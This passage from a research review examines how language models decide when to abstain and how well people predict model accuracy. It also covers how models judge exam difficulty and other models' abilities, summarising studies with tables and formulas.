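Naming the reply had a very large effect, but raising the threshold had almost none. One version also declined up to 40% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if its confidence stayed the same. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions, so that declining was always correct. According to Moon, instructions to decline mattered more there than the size of the penalty.

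Models that decline more questions may still choose well which ones to answer. With the "I abstain" line, Moon's models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions but got 81% to 84% of those right, compared with 35% to 61% when they had to answer every question. At a threshold of 50%, however, they also declined many questions worth answering.

Moon compared this with a separate filter based on the model's probability that its answer was true, corrected using marked answers. At the 50% threshold, the filter kept answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At 90%, it kept answers to 4%, and 89% were right. When both methods answered the same number of questions, their accuracy did not clearly differ, so the filter's advantage was mainly in adjusting how many questions to answer. The filter also needed suitable marked answers, because one corrected on one set of trivia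 questions did worse on another set than the "I abstain" line at the 75% threshold.

Models barely took the threshold into account even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct, so uncertainty about that probability can't fully explain why they ignored the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, took it into account more often, but raising it from 50% to 90% changed how often they declined real questions by only about 3 percentage points.

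### Acting on confidence without knowing one's mistakes

The measurement view explains why calling an answer the model's own raises confidence when nothing relevant has changed. But wording does more than distort the reported number. Saxena and Upadhyay's sentences changed the model's decisions, so they must have affected whatever it used to decide.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give some support to the self-knowledge view in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They measured four models' confidence on factual questions, then repeated the questions with an option to decline. Confidence predicted which questions the models declined, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of the other factors the researchers considered. The analysis controlled for each question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly. For the other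 three models, this measure came from a different model. The researchers also changed the internal activity associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B, which declined less often when they raised it and more often when they lowered it.

A model can act on a confidence signal that is inaccurate. The models' stated confidence helped predict when they would decline, even though it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Inserted doubt can likewise change a decision even when the doubt is unjustified.

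The shared-difficulty view is about which questions get higher confidence, so a role that lowers every estimate is not evidence against it. More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or decline based on estimates of its own chance of success. The model chose which questions to answer no better than a version trained on another model's results, which suggests that it had learned which questions are hard in general. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, however, training on the model's own results worked slightly better.

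Even after training, decisions about whether to answer depended on irrelevant wording. At the 75% threshold, the trained OLMo model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words.", the model answered more than 90%.

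## How well people predict which questions a model will get right

People who use a language model judge it prospectively when they decide whether to give it a question, and retrospectively when they decide whether to trust its answer.

### Judging an answer the model has given

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions. Each model also explained its answers.

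In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They didn't see the model's confidence. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured that confidence using the model's token probabilities. For the trivia questions, they used the probability the model gave that its answer was true.

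| Answers from | ECE: model | ECE: people | AUROC: model | AUROC: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' token probabilities separated the two fairly well. People were also much worse calibrated than the token probabilities on the multiple-choice questions, mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. On the trivia questions, the difference in calibration was small.

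People may have overestimated the models partly because the researchers included more hard questions than usual, to spread the models' confidence evenly. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those that people judged. Someone with a realistic idea of how it does on ordinary trivia would have looked overconfident here, much like people who take a quiz with too many surprising answers. The choice of questions doesn't explain the gap in AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence.

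People had trouble judging the model's answers mainly because they didn't know the subjects. After judging each multiple-choice answer, they gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, the person was right 33% of the time and the model 39%. People who thought they knew a topic well were not detectably better at judging the model's answers on it.

Readers who can't check the facts have to rely on how the text is written, as people also do when they judge each other's knowledge. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants gave the same answer as a model about 75% of the time. There was no strong evidence that the model's correctness affected how often they agreed with it, but they agreed less when its responses were inconsistent.

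### Changing the explanation but not the answer

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the prompt for the model's explanation of its answer, telling the model to write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The explanation was either long (typically 64 to 115 words), short (24 to 34 words) or a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Another 179 people then judged the answers.

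People were much more confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was sure. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them recognise mistakes. Their AUROC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single sentences. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned "sure" and "not sure" regardless of whether the answer was likely to be right, so anyone who relied on these words was relying on a random signal.

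A prompt given to the model can therefore change a person's judgement of an answer even when the answer stays the same. It can also lead the model to invent reasons. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they then have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was not sure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

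The researchers then looked at what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. When GPT-3.5's confidence was at most 65%, they kept only the judgements people had made after reading "not sure". They kept only those made after "somewhat sure" when its confidence was between 65% and 75%, and only those made after "sure" when it was higher. They did the same for the other models, with different cutoffs.

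| Answers from | ECE: people, matched wording | AUROC: people, matched wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.111 | 0.689 |

Every figure is better than with the models' ordinary explanations. For GPT-3.5, the matched wording closed about two thirds of the gap in AUROC between people and the model. These results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the cutoffs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, GPT-3.5's figures were 0.203 and 0.649, still an improvement. On the other hand, nobody in the experiment saw consistently matched wording. People who did might learn that the words are reliable and pay more attention to them.

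Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Such wording is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, without showing them its answer. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 before-and-after judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. They didn't tell participants the name of any model.

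For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs where it was likely to, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on.

They also tested how well a program could predict whether people would revise an estimate. Predictions based only on whether the model's answer was right had an AUROC of 0.60. Adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. The best program was a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, which took both questions as input and reached 0.81. GPT-4, with ten examples in its prompt, reached only 0.64.

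The 0.81 probably overstates how predictable people are. The test pairs came from the two extremes of the predictions made by an earlier program, also a version of BERT, so the test left out most of the difficult cases. Still, people's revisions clearly follow a pattern. BERT predicts that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a model gives a wrong answer (46%) than after it gives a right one (32%). For example, a wrong answer to a simple question about colours makes them doubt that the model can do advanced chemistry, but a right answer hardly changes their expectations.

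People can be badly wrong when they infer from one correct answer that a model will get another question right. People who saw a model correctly work out a quantity in economics became more confident that it could do a sum with single-digit numbers, but Llama-2-70B got the first right and the second wrong. The model also kept track of who was playing where in one puzzle about a football team, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

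### A hard question passed and an easy one failed

Suppose a user thinks that a model is equally likely to be strong or weak. She expects a strong model to get 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, and a weak model to get 75% and 20% right. If the model gets a hard question right, the probability that it is strong rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.2}\approx0.78$$

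and the chance that it gets another hard question right is 0.78 × 0.7 + 0.22 × 0.2 ≈ 0.59. The other rows follow in the same way.

| What she has seen | Model is strong | Next hard question | Next easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 45% | 85% |
| Hard question passed | 78% | 59% | 91% |
| Easy question passed | 56% | 48% | 86% |
| Hard question failed | 27% | 34% | 80% |
| Easy question failed | 17% | 28% | 78% |
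| Hard question passed, easy one failed | 41% | 41% | 83% |

A correct answer to a hard question raises the user's estimate of the model's accuracy much more than a correct answer to an easy one, and a wrong answer to an easy question lowers it more than a wrong answer to a hard one. If the user sees the model pass a hard question and fail an easy one, the two results nearly cancel out. This is a sensible way to judge a pupil, because pupils who fail easy questions usually fail hard ones too. It works for a model only if the questions that are hard for people are also hard for the model. If the model gets 80% of both kinds right, the user's last estimate is about right for easy questions but 39 percentage points too low for hard ones.

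Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found this pattern in people's predictions about ChatGPT. They used 414 multiple-choice questions from school mathematics tests and measured each question's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, got 82% right and did about as well on questions people found hard as on those they found easy.

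On average, the 911 participants who made predictions about ChatGPT gave it an 80% chance of answering correctly, almost exactly its real success rate. But they gave it about 90% on the easiest questions, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low. Their predictions were also much less useful for identifying ChatGPT's mistakes than other participants' predictions were for identifying a person's.

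As in the example, participants who saw ChatGPT answer a question correctly also raised their estimate more when the question was harder, by about 1.6 points for every 10 points of extra difficulty. After a wrong answer, they lowered their estimate by about 0.8 points less for the same increase in difficulty.

People's sense of difficulty sometimes helps predict which questions a model will get right. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments, and human experts rated how difficult and feasible each prediction was. The experts' ratings tracked the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. How well people's sense of difficulty predicts a model's mistakes therefore depends on the model and the task, and a result for GPT-3.5 on school mathematics may not hold for current models.

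People also react to how humanlike a mistake is. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where to install a car seat or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. The less humanlike mistakes reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the humanlike ones did. Of the people who had seen the less humanlike mistakes, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the humanlike ones.

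### Why a more capable model can be harder to use

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's usefulness depends on which questions people give it. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries both may correctly conclude that A is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude from B's success with multivariable calculus that B can do all mathematics.

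If she then gives A 100 arithmetic questions, it gets them all right. If she gives B 100 questions of each kind, it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses ten, A scores 100 and B scores −800, although B can answer every question that A can. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues in economic terms that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable.

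To test the idea on real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. Let $y$ be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $b$ be a person's estimate of the chance that it is right after seeing one other answer. The score for a question is

$$yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $\alpha$ is how many times more a wrong answer matters than a right one. A user with these priorities should rely on the model only when $b$ is above $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% if $\alpha$ is 1 and 99% if $\alpha$ is 99. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total possible for that model, so a perfect score is 1.

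| Model | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the study's eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

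The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong, and is roughly the average of $1-b$ on those questions. A score of about 0.38 or 0.39 therefore means people would have given the model a chance of just over 60% on questions it went on to fail. GPT-4 and the much weaker Alpaca both scored about this much, and the difference of 0.013 between them is small for a sample of 500 question pairs. The estimates of $b$ also came from BERT, not directly from people.

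Dividing by the highest possible total also removes nearly all the advantage GPT-4 would otherwise get from making fewer mistakes. Someone who sent every question to the same one of the two models would still do better with GPT-4. The results are stronger evidence that people fail to anticipate any of these models' mistakes than that they are worse at anticipating GPT-4's.

### Practice and a visible track record

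Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether people learn where a model is reliable. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics question to a person or an AI system, and after each decision they learned whether the one they chose had answered correctly. Half of the questions were easy for people and half were hard, and colours marked which were which.

| Questions | Person gets right | AI gets right |
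|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

At the end, participants decided whether people or the AI should answer ten more easy questions and ten more hard ones. The best choice was to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants chose this, and 34% gave all the questions to the AI. When the researchers presented the AI as an impersonal "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% gave all the questions to the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that a humanlike presentation encourages people to assume that an AI that does well on hard questions must do well on easy ones.

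Many participants may also have had too little evidence. Someone who tried the person and the AI 15 times each on the easy questions would see a difference of 12 percentage points on average, but chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 16. The mistake also lowered the expected score only slightly, since giving every question to the AI would yield 13.2 right answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice. Neither the limited evidence nor the small loss explains why the presentation made a difference.

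In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed each of 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The researchers arranged for each person to see one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results and bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A bid of 25 cents would break even if the tool succeeded half the time.

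| Success rate in the record | Average bid | Success rate at which the bid breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

People bid less after a worse record, but a fall of 40 points in the success rate reduced their bids by the equivalent of only 12 points. They may still have read the record correctly. They had to write the descriptions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their ability to do it, and cautious people bid less than they expect to win.

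The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ratings of how useful participants expected AI to be fell slightly more after failures on simple diagrams. Dreyfuss and Raux may have found a different result because their participants saw only one answer before revising their estimate. The difficulty of a single question is an important clue when people have no other evidence, but ten results and a summary show the success rate directly.

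In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) looked for effects of feedback in 74 earlier studies of people working with AI. Only ten of the studies included conditions in which people were told the correct answer after each decision. The researchers compared how well people did with AI to how well the people or the AI did alone, whichever was better, and expressed the difference in standard deviations.

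| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| With explanations from the AI | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results, which fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that explanations make people more confident without helping them spot mistakes. The two positive figures are uncertain because their margins of error include zero. None of the studies compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the results. Feedback can also improve people's skill at the task without improving their judgement of the AI. In three studies with data on individual decisions, people learned to follow a more accurate AI over time, but only when they had useful clues.

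### Judging one's own performance with a model's help

People who answer questions with a model's help must judge the model's answers to estimate their own scores. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), they scored about 3 points higher than a baseline for people without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The usual pattern in which the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most was weak or absent.

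We would expect people who can't tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones to overestimate their scores, because they count its mistakes as successes. But people also overestimate their scores on hard tests when they work alone, so the model's help may not account for all 4 points. The link with skill may be weaker because everyone had similar help, which made their scores depend less on their own ability.

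In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Fernandes argues that AI tools should encourage people to reflect on how they work. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 704 people who practised fraction arithmetic and then took a six-question test without help. During practice, most could ask a language model for hints or complete answers. Some also received short notes about how they had used the model and what that meant for their practice.

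The notes made people less likely to ask for complete answers and raised their test scores by about 5 percentage points, but didn't detectably improve their judgement of their own performance. People in every group underestimated their scores, by an average of 0.93 questions for those who had practised without AI and 0.53 to 0.68 for the groups with AI. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. People's confidence in individual answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in all the groups, with an average AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76. This excludes the 303 people who got every test question right or every one wrong, because AUROC can't be calculated without both right and wrong answers.

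The two studies are compatible because Fernandes and colleagues asked people about a score they had achieved with a model, while Maier and colleagues asked about a test they took alone. Practising with a model may also have had little effect on how people judged themselves because they used it sparingly. Among those who had the model but received no notes or other incentive to do the work themselves, fewer than 40% ever asked it for a complete answer.

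## How well models judge people and other models

Test developers usually try out a new exam question on students to measure how hard it is before it counts towards anyone's mark. This is slow and risks leaking the question. A language model that could judge difficulty from the text would save much of this work, but it would have to predict what students find hard, which may differ from what models find hard.

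### Exam questions and real students

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from four exams. The prompt gave each question with its correct answer. They compared the ratings with real students' results using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the questions in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

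| Exam | Questions | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The models agreed more with one another than with the students, perhaps only because they react to the same features of a question, such as its length, whether or not those features make it harder for students. The models also overestimated the students, with ratings clustered at the easy end of the scale. That error doesn't affect a rank correlation, so the low correlations in the table come from putting the questions in the wrong order.

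Telling a model that it was a weak, average or strong student sometimes improved its agreement with real students and sometimes reduced it. The role usually changed the model's own accuracy by less than one percentage point. For example, GPT-4o normally got 95.2% of the medical questions right, and 96.0% when told it was a weak student.

Averaging a model's ratings over the different roles worked better, raising average agreement from 0.28 to 0.35 and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise cancelling out, not to successful role-play. On the SAT, where each rating was easy, medium or hard, an average can also separate questions that a single rating leaves tied.

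The ratings barely predicted which questions the model itself would get wrong. The average AUROC was 0.56, and the highest was 0.67, for GPT-5. Li and colleagues conclude that models lack introspection, but their test of it is weak. They gave the model the answer and asked how hard the question was, not whether the model would get it right.

Newer models do better. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, found that Claude Opus 5's difficulty ratings correlated with students' results at 0.44 on 201 of the same medical questions and at 0.49 on a licensing exam for physician assistants. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, did better when it judged which of two questions was harder (0.42 and 0.44 on the two exams) than when it rated questions one at a time (0.35 and 0.41). A comparison doesn't require the model to know how able the students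 are, but some of the gain may also come from averaging, because each question was in at least 40 comparisons.

### Whether knowledge gets in the way

A model that can answer nearly every question on an exam makes few mistakes from which to judge which questions are hard. Li and colleagues looked at the third of medical questions that students found hardest, and 70% of these were each solved by more than 90% of the models. The figure for all the medical questions was 76%, so difficulty for students made little difference to the models.

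Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge, after people's tendency to overestimate what others know. The models similarly rated the questions as too easy. People often make this mistake because they judge a question's difficulty by whether they can answer it themselves, but there is little sign that the models did this. If they had, they would have rated the questions they got wrong as harder, and the AUROC of 0.56 means they rated them only slightly harder.

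Models that knew more generally judged better. Based on the study's figures, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its agreement with students was about 0.9 across the 21 models. The relationship almost disappeared among the nine models that got more than 90% right, where extra knowledge had stopped helping but did no clear harm. Showing the models the answers may have harmed their judgement, as reading the answer first can harm a teacher's.

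Models are more comparable to people when they have to behave like someone who knows less. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had models play whole classes of students with different abilities, and used their answers to estimate how hard questions from a US national maths test were. The estimates separated questions that real students found easy from those they found hard with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90. Models that were weaker at maths were often better at imitating struggling students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) warns that simulated students tend to be too alike, and if nearly all of them get a question right, their answers can't be used to estimate how hard it is.

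Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play characters who could not hear or understand something said in the scene. Eleven open models used the hidden information 67 to 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, although most of them could correctly state what the character perceived. Five of six commercial models rarely used it. People under the curse of knowledge misjudge what someone else knows, whereas these open models often judged it correctly but failed to act on it. The problem stopped when Zhang gave the models only what the character had observed. That remedy is not available for people, such as teachers setting exams, because nobody can remove a fact from their memory.

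### Similar mistakes without a judgement of difficulty

A model can do badly on the same tasks as people without being able to judge which tasks people find hard. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tested models on 58 puzzles from the *New York Times* game Spelling Bee. Players get seven letters and list words that use only those letters and include one compulsory letter. If the letters are A, G, I, L, N, O and W, and W is compulsory, "wagon" counts but "along" doesn't. The game's publisher had results from 10,000 players for each puzzle.

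The models tended to miss the same words that people missed, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.42, but no model rated the difficulty of any word. A program that missed long words more often than short ones would probably show some overlap too, because people also find fewer long words. However, about 91% of players found "data" and 89% found "papa", while the models missed them in 94% and 96% of attempts. Players could use hints, which may have raised their scores.

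A person or model can also judge whether others will answer correctly without sharing their mistakes. For example, a teacher who never gets a multiplication wrong can still know that pupils struggle with 7 × 8.

On the exams, models' mistakes were about as good a guide to difficulty for students as their ratings were. When Li and colleagues estimated difficulty from the 21 models' mistakes, the correlation with students' results averaged 0.28, the same as for the average model's ratings. They describe the mistakes as a worse guide than the ratings, but this is true only for the better judges, such as GPT-4.1. Xiong and colleagues combined Gemma's comparisons with measures of how confidently other models answered the questions. This raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.45 on one exam and from 0.45 to 0.48 on the other, but given the margins of error, this may not be a real improvement.

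### Guessing a model's accuracy from its name

Models judge one another's overall ability better than they judge what students find hard. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) asked models what share of a benchmark's questions an AI system would get right. The prompt included the system's name, a few public facts about it and some sample questions from the benchmark, but none of the system's results on that benchmark.

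Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each ranked 77% to 80% of pairs of systems correctly. Assuming that the newer system is better ranks 64% correctly. In a separate test, Claude ranked 81.7% of pairs correctly when given only the names and sample questions, and 82.0% when given the full description.

Some of this may be memory of published results. On benchmarks released after its training data ended, Claude ordered pairs correctly only 2 percentage points more often than sorting by release date did, and the margin of error included zero. However, *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-5 predicted 79 newly reported scores from descriptions of the experiments with an average error of 15 points, compared with 25.5 for always guessing the average score.

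Shan and colleagues move Claude's estimate a quarter of the way towards 50%, then treat it as if it were four results. If the adjusted estimate is $m$ and the system gets $k$ of $n$ questions right, the prediction becomes

$$\frac{k+4m}{n+4}$$

For example, an estimate of 70% becomes 65% after the adjustment. The adjusted estimate counts as four results, so if the system then gets three of seven questions right, the prediction is (2.6 + 3)/(4 + 7), or 51%. Before any results came in, the estimate was about as accurate as four to eight real results would have been. In simulations, it gave almost no benefit after seven results.

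### Choosing between two peers

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, the prompt gave the model its teammate's record. A model that has to build such a record itself must sometimes try a peer that looks worse, because that peer's early results may have been bad luck.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model pass simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers, 50 times in a row. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the prompt listed how often the model had tried each peer and how often that peer had been right, and included a note that a peer with few attempts might deserve another try. In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds and stay with it, even when it was the worse one.

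With only a 10-point difference in accuracy between the peers, picking the wrong one is hard to avoid. Even after 25 tries of each, chance would typically move the measured difference about 14 points from the true one. But Qwen also often gave nearly all the questions to a peer that was right only 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time, and a few more tries would have shown which was better.

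A standard rule for this problem gives each peer a score and picks the higher one:

$$\text{success rate}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $n$ is the number of times the model has tried that peer. Suppose peer A has failed its only question and peer B has answered five of nine correctly. A scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52 and B scores 0.56 + 0.51 = 1.07, so the model tries A again. A model that chose peers by success rate alone might never return to A.

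The researchers tested whether Qwen could follow this rule with one peer that was right 60% of the time and another that was right 40% of the time. They counted how often it chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| What Qwen had | Runs that ended with the worse peer |
|---|---|
| The record | 50% |
| The record and the rule | 23% |
| The record and the calculated scores | 0% |

Given only the record, Qwen did no better than it would have by tossing a coin at the start and sticking with the result. It could use the scores but couldn't reliably calculate them.

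In a more realistic test, GPT-5 worked on science questions with three small models and consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may have been the best of the three, but GPT-5 had hardly tried the others. When ten copies of Qwen each held different information, asking them to balance trying new peers against going back to good ones worked worse than choosing peers at random.

### Descriptions of a peer's strengths

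A model given a description of its peers might not need to test them. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from seven developers carry out research, customer-service and software-tool tasks, and let them pass parts to one another. The researchers first measured each model's success rate at seven skills, such as numerical computation, then counted how often a model delegated to the peer with the highest rate at the skill that seemed to be needed.

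| Information about peers | Delegations | Chose the best peer |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Profiles from public sources, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% |
| Measured success rates, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% |
| Summaries by two other models, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured success rates, on request | 122 | 29.5% |

With ten peers, picking at random would find the best one about 10% of the time. Models did little better when they had only names, and the profiles from public sources did not help. Models did best when they could look up the success rates, but mainly because they made fewer wrong choices. They chose the best peer about 36 times, compared with 48 with names alone, and chose other peers 86 times, compared with 291. The researchers used the same success rates to decide which peer was best, so a model that looked them up could see the right choice.

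Better choices didn't improve scores on the research tasks. The average score was 40.7% with names only and 40.8% with success rates on request, and no description made a detectable difference overall. One reason is that the models rarely delegated. With names only, they delegated between 0.02 and 0.41 times per task, depending on its type.

Gao and colleagues estimate that giving every task to the best peer would raise average scores by 15 to 31 points. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a peer completes whole tasks at its success rate for one skill. Much of the gain would come from replacing weak models with strong ones, which requires little knowledge of each model's particular strengths. Some models also favoured their own developer's models. GPT-5.5 chose another OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though over only 52 delegations, while Gemini 3.1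 Pro chose other Google models less often than expected by chance.

### What a record adds to knowing which questions are hard

A peer's success rate means little without some idea of how hard the questions were. Shan and colleagues compared several ways of predicting a system's accuracy on a new benchmark before it had answered anything:

| Prediction based on | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Always guessing 50% | 19.7 points |
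| The system's record on other benchmarks | 20.3 points |
| Claude's estimate | 16.8 points |
| The system's record elsewhere and other systems' results on this benchmark | 14.3 points |

The system's record was useless alone, but combining it with evidence of how hard the benchmark was for others gave the best prediction. A model can partly make up for a missing record if it recognizes the system's name. For systems released after the models' training data ended, ranking by published scores on other benchmarks put 83% of pairs in the right order, better than any of the models did without seeing those scores.

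A system's name helps much less in predicting which of its answers are right. When Xiao and colleagues removed the name from their predictor's input, AUROC hardly fell. A name mostly shows how good a system is overall, so it raises or lowers every prediction together, whereas ranking one system's answers depends on which questions are hard. On four of five large benchmarks, Claude's estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but its ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions.

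General difficulty and overall success rates are still not enough to divide work well. Suppose peer A gets 80% of coding questions and 40% of history questions right, while peer B gets 50% and 70%. On an equal mix, both get 60% right, but sending coding to A and history to B gives 75%. Seeing this requires a long record broken down by subject. With only ten history results per peer, luck would typically shift the measured 30-point difference by about 21 points.
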